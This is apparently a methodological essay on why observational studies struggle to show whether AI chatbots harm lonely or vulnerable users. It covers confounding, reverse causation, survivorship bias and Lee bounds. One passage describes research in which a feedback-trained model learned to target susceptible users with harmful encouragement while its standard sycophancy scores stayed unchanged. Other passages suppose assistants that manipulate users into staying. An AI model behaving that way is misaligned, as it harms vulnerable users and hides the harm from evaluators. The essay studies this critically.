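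Adjustment can also hide a real effect. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, whereas neuroticism, the size of a user's social network and problematic use were among the factors that mattered. But problematic use may result from heavy use and then make people lonelier, in which case holding it constant would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to find. The same is true of network size if heavy users stop seeing their friends. Ideally, researchers would measure such factors before people start using the assistant.

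### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records to compare "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random selection of that mode's users. Automated classifiers found more emotional content in the power users' conversations on every measure. For example, the assistant used pet names more than twice as often. Yet in 4,076 survey responses the two groups differed only slightly. Power users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

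These comparisons are between group averages, and there is little scope to adjust them because the platform collected few details about its users. It did not record their gender, for instance. Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time and found a small number whose conversations became more emotional, but they could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives caused the change.

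The researchers' clearest evidence of self-selection comes from comparing voice and text conversations. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in a separate trial, they found no clear evidence of such a difference. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. The trial gave many participants set topics, which may have reduced any real effect of voice. Still, anyone with only the usage data would probably have attributed much of the difference to the voice feature.

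### When the reply depends on the user

Confounding affects estimates of the effects of an assistant's replies, as well as those of the amount or kind of use, because the replies depend on what users reveal. If an assistant gives the number of a crisis line mainly to people who mention suicide, most of those who receive it will be at high risk, so a simple comparison with other users would make giving the number look harmful.

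The same can happen with flattery or reassurance. Suppose an assistant strongly validates the feelings of 40 per cent of vulnerable users, because they tell it about their troubles, and 10 per cent of others. Among 1,000 users, 200 of them vulnerable, it validates 80 people from each group. Suppose also that validation has no effect, and that 60 per cent of vulnerable users and 10 per cent of others are depressed a month later. Then 35 per cent of the validated users are depressed, against 17 per cent of the rest, only because vulnerable users are more likely both to receive validation and to become depressed.

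Phang and colleagues found that, in real conversations, users who described ChatGPT as a friend tended to receive more pet names from it. The model may have encouraged the attachment, or the users may have spoken affectionately first and the model responded in kind. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model is pushing someone towards emotional use or going along with what the user already wanted.

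Training could also lead a model to single out susceptible people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2 per cent rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to identify these susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged them to give in, while behaving normally with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

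The experiment shows that this training method can produce targeting, but language models played the users, so it can't show that any public assistant does the same. Later evidence is mixed and indirect. The pet names Phang and colleagues observed in 2025 are consistent with targeting but have a more innocent explanation. Sharma and colleagues' preference-model test showed no clear preference for disempowering replies, but an average across prompts can hide different treatment of a small minority.

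If a model targeted vulnerable users for manipulation, usage data would mislead in two ways. First, the average rate would look reassuringly low. A model that manipulated users in half of its conversations with 2 per cent of them, and in none with anyone else, would have an overall rate of about 1 per cent if everyone chatted equally often. Second, even if a researcher found those conversations, the manipulated users would mostly be people who were already likely to do badly, so the effect of the manipulation would be hard to separate from that of their earlier troubles.

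Logs offer a partial remedy, because the assistant can respond only to information it receives. If researchers have everything that a given model version received, including stored memories and custom instructions, they can compare conversations that match on all of it. Any difference between the replies then comes from randomness in how the model generates text, not from the user's hidden troubles. But logs often lack the memories, and two users rarely write the same thing. When they do, the model may well reply in much the same way, which leaves little to compare.

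### Whether self-selection settles the question of harm

Even if heavy users were already struggling, the assistant may still have harmed them, just as a hospital can give an infection to someone who was already ill. Sunny Tang, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, made a related point to HealthDay, urging companies to plan for the fact that people with mental illness will use their products.

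Selection and harm can also occur together. If daily use in the invented population of 10,000 raised the rate of depression among vulnerable users from 60 to 70 per cent and still had no effect on anyone else, depression among daily users would rise from 24.0 to 26.8 per cent, and the odds ratio from 1.30 to 1.51. Selection would account for 4.4 points of the 7.2-point gap between daily users and other people, and harm for 2.8. Self-selection increases the average harm among daily users, which would be only 2 points if they were a random sample of the population, a fifth of which is vulnerable.

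It is uncertain whether vulnerable users are the most affected. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger among people who used the app intensely or disclosed more to it. This could mean that deeper involvement does more harm, or that the unhappiest people get the most involved. They found no sign that the link was stronger among people with few confidants. Intense use was more strongly associated with higher well-being in that group, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy use hurt isolated people most. Confounding could also distort these subgroup comparisons.

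A better test would measure loneliness and mental health before people start using an assistant, and include enough vulnerable people to estimate its effect on them separately.

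## Reverse causation between distress and chatbot use

A single survey can show that lonely people use chatbots more, but not which came first. Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times, a design known as a panel. If heavy users in January are lonelier in May than their January loneliness would predict, chatbot use may be making them lonelier. If people who are lonely in January go on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict, loneliness may be driving use, which is reverse causation, possibly while use also increases loneliness.

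### Two equations for two directions

Let L(t) be a person's loneliness in survey t and C(t) her chatbot use. The standard method, the cross-lagged panel model, fits one equation for each direction:

L(t+1) = a₁ + b₁L(t) + c₁C(t) + error

C(t+1) = a₂ + b₂C(t) + c₂L(t) + error

The b coefficients measure how strongly loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. The coefficient c₁ shows whether use predicts later loneliness among people who are equally lonely now, and c₂ shows whether loneliness predicts later use among people who use chatbots equally now.

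This method is weak because one survey is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is. Imagine two women who both rate their loneliness at 6 out of 10 in January. One talks to a chatbot every day and the other never does. If long-term loneliness draws people to chatbots, the daily user is probably lonely most of the time, while the other woman is more likely to be having an unusually bad month. By May the daily user is still at 6 and the other is back at 3. This difference appears in the model as an effect of the chatbot, even though the chatbot didn't cause it.

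The false effect can be large. Suppose a stable trait determines both how lonely people usually are and how much they usually use chatbots, and everything else is random variation from survey to survey. Neither loneliness nor use affects the other. If the trait and the random variation each have a variance of 1, then L(t) and C(t) each have a variance of 2, and their covariances with each other and with L(t+1) are all 1. The regression coefficients must therefore satisfy

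2b₁ + c₁ = 1 and b₁ + 2c₁ = 1,

so b₁ and c₁ are both 1/3. By the same reasoning c₂ is also 1/3. The researcher would report a vicious circle between loneliness and chatbots in a population where neither affects the other. If two separate traits set the usual levels and correlate at only 0.5, the false coefficients are still about 0.13.

The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by first splitting each measurement into a stable part and a temporary one:

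L(t) = average loneliness in survey t + A + x(t)

C(t) = average use in survey t + B + y(t)

Here A and B are the person's lasting differences from the average, and x(t) and y(t) are her departures from her own usual level. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the departures:

x(t+1) = b₁x(t) + c₁y(t) + error

y(t+1) = b₂y(t) + c₂x(t) + error

Now c₁ shows whether a person who uses a chatbot more than she usually does is later lonelier than she usually is. In the invented population she isn't, because A and B account for the trait. The method needs at least three surveys, since two can't distinguish someone's usual level from a temporary departure.

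The model can also miss harm that occurred before the first survey. If years of chatbot use had already made someone lonelier, and both her use and her loneliness then stayed high, the harm would be part of A and B. The model also doesn't remove confounders that change during the study, such as a bereavement.

### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the largest panel on chatbot companionship. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, counts 2,149 people, half in the United Kingdom, 28 per cent in the United States, 14 per cent in Canada and 8 per cent in Australia. Of all the participants, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three.

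Each survey covered the previous four months and asked how often people had turned to chatbots for company, everyday conversation or help with life decisions. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent had done so. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with both a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader measure of social connection.

On both measures, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. Increased use, in turn, predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but did not significantly predict a fall in social connection. The evidence is therefore more consistent for loneliness leading to chatbot use than for the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

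In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which chatbots are unlikely to reshape within months. That is plausible, but measurement error could also explain the results. A single question is usually noisier than a longer scale. If isolation makes people turn to chatbots within the same four months, their use partly reflects isolation that the question missed, so use would predict later isolation even if it had no effect. A broader, steadier measure leaves less room for this error, and on that measure the association was not significant. The two results may also differ less than they seem to, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is not significant.

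At least one news report overstated these findings. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) claims in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier" and reports that people felt less socially connected after increasing their use, a result that Folk and Dunn did not find.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including relocations, breakups, new relationships and parenthood. According to Hedrih, people tended to feel less connected after a breakup, but none of the events predicted a later increase in chatbot use. This is some evidence against these events as confounders, because a confounder has to affect both connection and chatbot use. But someone might turn to a chatbot in the week of a breakup, and the increase would then appear in the same survey as the breakup, not the next one. A checklist of events also omits gradual changes, such as worsening depression or a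 fading friendship.

The timing of surveys can make isolation look like an effect of chatbot use. Say a woman's husband falls ill two weeks before a survey. She starts talking to a chatbot at once, so the survey records more use. The question about isolation covers the past four months, so her answer may mostly reflect the time before he fell ill. Her isolation then shows up in the next survey, after her chatbot use, although the illness caused both.

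### Teenagers, students and Character.AI users

Research on teenagers has also found that distress precedes dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes a similar one-way result, in which the wish to escape and the wish for company linked mental health problems to dependence. Both papers may well be describing the same study, so the second account shouldn't count as a replication.

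Dependence also differs from use. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* notes that frequent use may be productive help with studying, whereas dependence on an AI's reassurance may reflect insecurity. If a dependence scale asks about insecurity, anxious teenagers will score higher partly because of how the researchers defined dependence. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* uses the term for excessive reliance on AI in academic work, which has little to do with companionship. It also notes that studies have linked smartphone addiction and depressive symptoms in both directions, so later studies may not replicate a single one-way result for AI.

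A chatbot could also affect the same person in opposing ways that might cancel out. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's support may comfort lonely students but also make them more anxious about real conversations, which could leave them lonelier.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who surveyed Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, later followed some of the app's users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being at the end (coefficient −0.03), after adjustment for initial well-being and use at the end. It had an indirect association, also −0.03, through later use. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so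 a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower well-being.

The second link in that chain has the same problem as an ordinary survey because the study measured later use and later well-being at the same time. Unhappiness during the year could therefore have increased use. The proposed explanation, that chatbots displace human company, relies on a third measurement from the same survey. People who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). The same pattern would appear if people first lost company for another reason, such as a close friend moving away, and then became less happy and used the app more.

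The missing direct association also does not show that use is harmless. The analysis held later use constant, so its estimate excluded any harm from continued use of the app. A cross-lagged model would omit later use and give a coefficient of roughly −0.06, the sum of the direct and indirect associations. With only two surveys, however, stable differences between people could account for a coefficient of that size.

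### The gap between surveys

Folk and Dunn's surveys were four months apart, while those of Zhang and colleagues were about a year apart. The time between surveys matters because effects can build up or fade. Dunn found in earlier research that people feel more connected immediately after talking to a chatbot, and argues that this is compatible with greater isolation months later.

A simple calculation shows how much the gap can change the result. Imagine that one extra unit of chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.2 units a month later, that half of any departure from a person's usual use or loneliness carries over to the next month, and that loneliness has no effect on use. After k months, the cross-lagged coefficient is

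k × 0.2 × 0.5^(k−1).

This gives 0.2 after one month, 0.1 after four months and about 0.001 after twelve. A researcher with annual surveys would conclude that use has no effect, and one with monthly surveys would find a clear effect in the same people.

The right gap may also differ between the two directions. Someone who feels lonely can open a chatbot the same evening, whereas losing touch with friends may take months. A researcher therefore can't compare c₁ with c₂ and treat the larger as the main cause, because the chosen gap may suit one direction better. Frequent short surveys would let researchers compare several gaps, but asking people every evening whether they feel lonely could affect their answers.

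### Adoption after a bad spell

People often start using a companion app when something has gone wrong, so a comparison of users before and after they start begins from an unusually bad point. Economists call a similar pattern in job training Ashenfelter's dip. People's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enrol, so some of the later rise would have happened anyway.

The recovery is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If two measurements of loneliness correlate at r and are equally variable, people who are d points above average the first time will, on average, be r × d points above it the second time. If the correlation is 0.6 and an app has no effect, people who download it when they are 10 points lonelier than average will, on average, be only 6 points lonelier than average at the next measurement. A company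 could still advertise that four-point drop as a benefit of the app.

A before-and-after comparison can also err in the opposite direction. If someone's depression is already getting worse when she downloads the app, her later decline will look like an effect of the app. The average result depends on how many new users were about to recover and how many were about to get worse, and researchers can't learn either number from the before-and-after figures.

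Regression to the mean can distort results even when researchers compare new users with equally distressed people who didn't download the app. Suppose 4 per cent of new users' social media posts normally express loneliness, compared with 2.5 per cent of non-users' posts. To match the groups, the researcher picks non-users who happened to reach 4 per cent that year. The following year, the new users are still at 4 per cent, but the comparison group has returned to 2.5 per cent. The app appears to have raised the share of lonely posts by 1.5 percentage points, although its users' share didn't change.

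### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to solve these problems with several years of Reddit posts. They searched the main forum for Replika, a companion app, and treated the 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" as active users. They then collected everything each person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika communities.

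They used three control groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from general forums about films and cute animals who didn't post about AI assistants. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned each person in it a day when they had been active.

Yuan and colleagues used the earlier posts to estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with that posting history belonged to the Replika group. The estimate used how often people posted, their use of the 500 most common words, the psychological categories of their words, and how often they had already expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then compared people with similar scores. This matching kept 1,984 of the Replika users, or 57 per cent, so the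 results don't describe the rest. The researchers also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among Replika users with the change in each control group.

In the matched comparison, Replika users' expressions of loneliness were 91 per cent higher relative to the chatbot group, 106 per cent relative to the voice-assistant group and 63 per cent relative to the group without AI. Expressions of suicidal ideation were 52, 28 and 38 per cent higher, respectively. Difference-in-differences also showed significant increases in both relative to all three groups. The evidence on depression is less consistent. Relative to the voice-assistant group, the matched comparison showed a small, non-significant decrease, while difference-in-differences showed a significant increase.

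The large percentages for loneliness may reflect changes in the control groups more than changes among Replika users. Yuan and colleagues report a mean difference of 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the control groups. If these are proportional changes from one year to the next, as they appear to be, Replika users' expressions of loneliness rose by only about 3 per cent, while those of the control groups fell by 30 to 47 per cent.

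Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if matching had selected control users in an unusually lonely year. Its effect would be limited, however, because the groups differed by at most 0.42 standard deviations on any characteristic even before matching. The controls' decline might also reflect a general improvement that Replika users did not share, perhaps because of Replika. For suicidal ideation, the users' own language changed more, with a rise of about 12 per cent, compared with falls of 10 to 19 per cent among the controls.

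Matching on past posts can remove differences that were visible in those posts. If Replika users had always written more about loneliness, or posted more, the researchers could find control users who did the same. After matching, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations remained on at least one characteristic, which is just under the limit of 0.25 that Yuan and colleagues applied but above the 0.1 that some researchers insist on.

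Matching can't account for what people never wrote down, or for what happened to them just as they took up the app. For example, a man might express loneliness in 2 per cent of his posts for eleven months. Then his partner dies, the figure rises to 6 per cent, and a month later he joins a Replika forum. His average for the year before is only 2.3 per cent, so he is matched with someone who was never especially lonely. If he remains at 6 per cent for the next year because he is grieving, Replika will appear to have caused the rise from 2.3 to 6 per cent.

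Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events could have influenced their results, and their interviews with 18 users of companion apps include a man who had lost his girlfriend and chose a chatbot persona that reminded him of her. The interviews also contain evidence for an effect of chatbot use, from a young woman who said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough.

The researchers plotted the groups' trends and saw no systematic divergence before the starting date. But they smoothed the curves and judged them by eye, which could hide a sharp deterioration in the last few weeks before that date. The control groups don't help much with this problem. People rarely join an Alexa forum because they are lonely, and the researchers assigned the starting dates for the film and animal fans. A more informative control group would be people who had just joined a forum about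 loneliness or breakups, since they too would probably be posting at a bad moment.

The starting date is also flawed because a person's first post may not coincide with their first use of the app. One person in the Replika forum had been losing friends and asked whether the app might help and was worth the money. If she later signed up and wrote about "my Replika", the study would date her use from a post she wrote before trying it. Others may have used Replika for a year without posting and joined the forum only when something upset them, such as the company's removal of erotic role-play in early 2023. For them, the year before the first post already includes the app's effects, and the year after may include distress about whatever upset them.

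Joining a forum also changes where people write. Only the year after joining can include posts in Replika communities, where people discuss loneliness openly. Someone could express more loneliness on Reddit simply because she has found a place to talk about it. Repeating the analysis without the Replika communities would show how much this matters.

With users' consent, researchers could link the sign-up dates in Replika's records to the users' Reddit posts and plot expressions of loneliness month by month. If loneliness was already rising before people signed up, the app can't have caused that part of the rise.

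## Survivorship among retained users

Even with accurate sign-up dates, researchers usually learn most about the people who keep using an assistant. If the assistant's effect on people influences whether they leave, a study of those who stayed will overestimate or underestimate the harm. This error is called survivorship bias.

Suppose an assistant persuades a man to cut off his brother. If he regrets it and deletes his account, a survey of current users will miss him, and the assistant will look safer than it is. If he instead comes to rely on the assistant for company, he may still be using it a year later, after many contented users have left, and a survey at that point will make harm look more common than it is. Manipulation that encourages continued use makes this second error more likely, because the people it works on tend to stay.

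### Two versions that do equal harm

Suppose versions A and B of an assistant each start with 1,000 users and each harm 100 of them. Within three months, each version loses 20 per cent of its unharmed users. A loses 60 per cent of its harmed users in that time, while B, which is better at making people feel needed, loses only 10 per cent.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
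| Harmed users | 100 | 100 |
| Unharmed users who stay | 720 | 720 |
| Harmed users who stay | 40 | 90 |
| All users who stay | 760 | 810 |
| Harm among those who stay | 5.3% | 11.1% |

The true rate of harm is 10 per cent for both, but a survey of current users would make B look twice as harmful as A. Even if B harmed only 50 people and kept 45 of them, the survey would find that 5.6 per cent of its users were harmed, still a higher rate than A's.

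Holding on to people it has harmed is a fault in B, and it may well be manipulative. But it is a different fault from harming more people, and a company that confused the two would look for the cause of B's bad result in the wrong place.

### Lee bounds

Economists faced a similar problem when evaluating job training. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) studied the Job Corps, a US programme for disadvantaged young people, using a randomised trial of applicants. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job, so comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups meant comparing different kinds of people. To correct for this, Lee trimmed the surplus from the group with more employed people.

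To apply this to the assistant, a researcher must have assigned users to A or B at random and must know how many left, but doesn't need to know what happened to them afterwards. The method assumes that everyone who would stay with A would also stay with B. B's 810 remaining users then consist of 760 who would have stayed with either version and 50 who stayed only because they got B. The share to trim is

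1 − (retention under A ÷ retention under B) = 1 − 0.76 ÷ 0.81 = 6.2 per cent, or 50 of 810.

The researcher can't tell which 50 these are, so she tries both extremes. If all 50 are harmed users, trimming them leaves 40 harmed users among 760, the same as under A, so the difference is zero. If all 50 are unharmed, trimming them leaves 90 harmed users among 760, or 11.8 per cent, which is 6.6 percentage points more than under A. Ignoring sampling error, B therefore raises the rate of harm by between zero and 6.6 points among people who would stay with either version. If both versions harm the same 100 people, the true answer is zero, but the researcher can't know that.

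The bounds cover only users who would stay whichever version they were given. Covering all 1,000 users in each group without further assumptions requires allowing for the possibility that all the leavers were harmed, or that none were, so the difference could be anywhere from −19 to +24 points. Similarly, in Lee's data from the Job Corps trial, assumption-free bounds on the wage effect four years after the trial began ran from −75 to +80 per cent, whereas trimming gave bounds of −3.7 to 11.2 per cent.

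That gain in precision depends on the assumption that B never drives away anyone whom A would keep. This assumption, which economists call monotonicity, could easily fail here. B's warmth might keep lonely people but put off others who find it cloying. Suppose 60 of the 760 people who stayed with A would have left B. Then only 700 people would stay with either version, and 110 of B's 810 would have left A. The failure can't be detected from the retention figures, which are still 76 and 81 per cent, but the correct bounds now run from −5.7 to +12.9 points.

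Even small violations of monotonicity can make the bounds misleading. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which monotonicity is roughly true and the real effect is zero, yet the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. In *Generalized Lee Bounds*, Semenova (2020) found that the assumption failed even in the Job Corps data. Her version of the method lets the effect on retention differ between groups of people, as long as characteristics recorded beforehand distinguish the groups. With an assistant, a sign-up survey might separate lonely users, whom B retains, from programmers, whom it annoys. Monotonicity would still have to hold within each group, and a lonely user who leaves because they hate being called "dear" would violate it.

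### Following people from their first use

Drug researchers have long known that people who have taken a medicine for years are a select group, because those who reacted badly have already stopped or died. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. An observational study compared women already taking hormone therapy with women who weren't, and the therapy appeared to protect against coronary heart disease. A later randomised trial found that it raised the risk. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't, they found a similar increase.

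Including long-term users can also suggest a harm that doesn't exist. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes research in which thiazide, a blood-pressure drug, seemed to be linked to tooth decay. The link disappeared when the researchers restricted the analysis to people starting treatment.

The remedy is the new-user design. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to a 2003 paper by Wayne Ray. Researchers find people who have gone without a treatment for a set period, such as twelve months, measure their characteristics before they start it, and follow them from the day they start. For an assistant, this would mean surveying everyone who signs up in a certain month as soon as they join, then following all of them, including those who quit on the second day.

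New users are harder to identify for chatbots than for prescription drugs. A company can see when a person first used its own assistant, but that person may have spent the previous two years using a rival's. The company would have to ask about earlier chatbot use in its sign-up survey.

A clear starting date also doesn't make new users comparable with people who never sign up, since loneliness may be the reason for signing up. Her et al. recommend comparing people who start one treatment with people who start another for the same reason, which here could mean new users of two similar companion apps. They also describe a variant that compares people who switch treatments with people who have a similar history but stay on the old one. This would suit the many users who start using a new model only after years with its predecessors.

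This design excludes most current users, which shrinks the sample, and studying a harm that takes three years to develop requires three years of follow-up. Researchers can also undo the design's benefits by analysing only the people who answer the last survey. Hansford and colleagues, for example, criticise a study of knee replacements for including only patients who provided data a year after surgery. This biases the comparison if the type of operation affects who responds and if something like persistent pain affects both response and recovery.

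### Accounting for people who leave

Researchers can correct for dropout with inverse-probability weighting, just as they can for differences in who submits ratings. Under version A, a harmed user has a 40 per cent chance of staying, so each of the 40 who remain represents 2.5 people. Each unharmed user who remains represents 1.25. The weighted totals are 100 harmed and 900 unharmed users, which restores the true harm rate of 10 per cent.

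To calculate these weights, the researcher needs to know which leavers were harmed before they left. A survey in week two could identify them if the harm had appeared by then and they left later. It would miss the man who realises what he has done to his brother and deletes the app the same night. If the researcher knows only that 76 per cent of all users stayed, everyone gets the same weight and the estimate remains at 5.3 per cent.

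A more direct remedy is to contact people who left. Lee notes that more intensive data collection can solve the problem of missing survey responses, but it can't reveal the wage of someone without a job. Under version A, 60 of the 240 leavers came to harm, and a random sample of leavers would show this if they all replied. If instead 20 per cent of harmed leavers and 40 per cent of the others reply, harmed people send only 14 per cent of the replies. The estimate for all 1,000 users is then 7.4 per cent, which is still too low but closer to the truth than 5.3 per cent. The company needs to get users' permission and email addresses at the start, because a survey inside the app can't reach someone who has deleted it.

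Researchers can also treat retention as an outcome. A company knows from its own records whether each person who signed up is still active, so survivorship can't distort the comparison between 76 and 81 per cent. But retention is hard to interpret, since people stay with an assistant because it is useful, and a user of a therapy app may leave because she feels better.

In the example, B keeps 50 more people than A, and all 50 are harmed users. A company that chose between the versions by retention would therefore choose the one that keeps more harmed users. To find out whether the extra users are harmed ones, it could ask everyone in week two whether the assistant had made their lives worse, then compare how many of those who said yes under each version were still using it in week twelve. This comparison is less reliable than one between all users, because the two versions might harm different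 sorts of people, but a large gap would be a reason to investigate.

### Heavy users in short experiments

Companies often test a new version by randomly assigning it to some users for a week or two. These A/B tests include only people who visit during the test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 users who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily users.

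In general, someone who visits on any given day with probability p enters a test of k days with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A person who opens an assistant about once every twenty days has a 51 per cent chance of entering a two-week test, while a daily user is certain to enter. Suppose these two groups are equal in size, and a new version harms 3 per cent of the daily users and 1 per cent of the lighter users. The overall rate of harm is 2 per cent, but the rate among people in the test would be 2.3 per cent. If the lighter users were more susceptible, the test would understate the harm instead.

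Longer tests reduce the bias slowly. Wang and colleagues show that when a product has many very light users, doubling the length of a test roughly halves the bias. They propose a correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and uses the change to extrapolate to a much longer test. In a simulated two-week test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction cut the average error from 0.022 to 0.002. When they added a novelty effect, which made the new feature more influential at first, the error fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

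The correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people use the product. Wang and colleagues advise checking this by comparing the number of active days in the two groups, and report that most experiments they know of barely change this number. But manipulation that works by bringing people back would change how often they use the product, so the correction is least reliable for studying this kind of manipulation, where researchers would especially want it.

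### The Ash studies

Two studies of people using Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, report that users improved and that greater use was associated with better outcomes. Neither study had a control group. Both samples were in distress at the start, so regression to the mean or ordinary recovery could account for some of the improvement. Everyone who wrote the two papers has a financial tie to Slingshot, through employment, advisor shares, a stipend or other funding. The company has an obvious interest in the finding that using its product more is good for people, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

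*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI called Ash by following 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. Their average score on a 27-point depression scale fell from 15.45 at the start to 10.21 at ten weeks. To be eligible, people had to complete at least one follow-up survey, so the sample excludes anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and never responded again. Even in this group, the share who had a session with Ash fell from 99 per cent in the first two weeks to 72 per cent in weeks five and six and 35 per cent in the second half of the year.

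Hull and colleagues kept surveying people who had stopped using Ash. At twelve months, 185 people responded, but only 106 had used Ash in the previous six months, so at least 79 respondents had stopped. The one-year results are therefore less exposed to survivorship bias than the usage figures suggest.

The ten-week results are more vulnerable to survivorship bias because only 159 of the 299 people responded. If the other 140 hadn't improved at all, the average fall in the depression score would be roughly 2.8 points, not 5.2. Hull and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and missing surveys, but their estimate is imprecise. Each extra point on the depression score could still raise the odds of a missing survey by up to 18 per cent.

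The link between engagement and improvement is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Hull and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by how their symptoms changed, then estimated the link within each group over two-week periods. Among the 57 per cent who did not respond to treatment, engagement one standard deviation higher went with a 0.8-point worsening in depression scores. Higher engagement went with an improvement of about 0.5 points among the 37 per cent who improved, and about 2 points among the 6 per cent who improved rapidly. Weighted by group size, these figures average to a worsening of 0.2 points, which is close to no link. Sorting people by their outcomes first is also a questionable way to find out what influences those outcomes, because it amounts to controlling for the result.

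Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied 1,284 new users who completed in-app surveys at the start and after four weeks. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a ten-point scale, with similarly modest gains in sleep, relationships and the number of days people left home. Agreement with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" didn't change, which is mildly reassuring about one kind of delusion.

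These people used Ash unusually often, opening it on a median of 19 days out of 28, compared with 11 days in a random sample of 1,000 other users. That sample included only people who were still active in their fourth week, so the typical person who signed up probably used Ash even less.

After adjustment for their initial scores, people who used Ash on more days reported slightly better outcomes. Ten extra days of use were associated with 0.27 points more life satisfaction, and no measure of engagement explained much more than 1 per cent of the remaining variation in people's functioning. The number of messages people sent had no significant association with these outcomes. These results would be consistent with a small benefit from regular use, but also with people using the app more because they felt better, since someone who feels no better after a week has little reason to continue.

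Survivorship could also produce the association. Suppose 400 people use Ash occasionally and 400 use it almost daily, and half of each group feel better after four weeks. Daily users are equally likely to complete the survey whether or not they feel better. Among occasional users, 40 per cent of those still struggling complete it, but only 20 per cent of those who feel better, because the rest have stopped using Ash. The survey would show improvement in a third of occasional users and half of daily users, although frequency of use made no difference. If occasional users who felt worse dropped out instead, the survey would hide a benefit of regular use. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have left for either reason.

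They nevertheless suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. Their data can't support that advice without information about the people who stopped returning. A company that followed the advice would retain more users whether or not those users were better off.

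## Changes over time in seasons, users, products and measuring tools

People keep joining and leaving an assistant, so its users in June are not quite the same people as its users in May. The season, the product and the software that labels conversations may have changed too. Any of these changes can raise the measured share of worrying conversations even if the model behaves as before.

### The rise in Anthropic's rated conversations

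Sharma and colleagues applied one classifier to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The share it flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most steeply from about June 2025. Signs of user vulnerability also became more common, and by November about 4 per cent of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. Markers that users had adopted false beliefs became more common from June, reached about 1 per cent of conversations in August, and then partly fell back.

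Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, so the new models are an obvious possible cause of the rise in the flagged rate. Sharma and colleagues checked whether users had simply moved to riskier subjects. The six subject areas with the highest flagged rates, among them mental health and personal relationships, took up a growing share of the ratings. But the flagged rate also rose within those areas, so the shift in subjects can't account for the whole increase. The researchers also noted that the rate rose over several months, with no immediate jump at release, and concluded that the release alone can't explain the rise.

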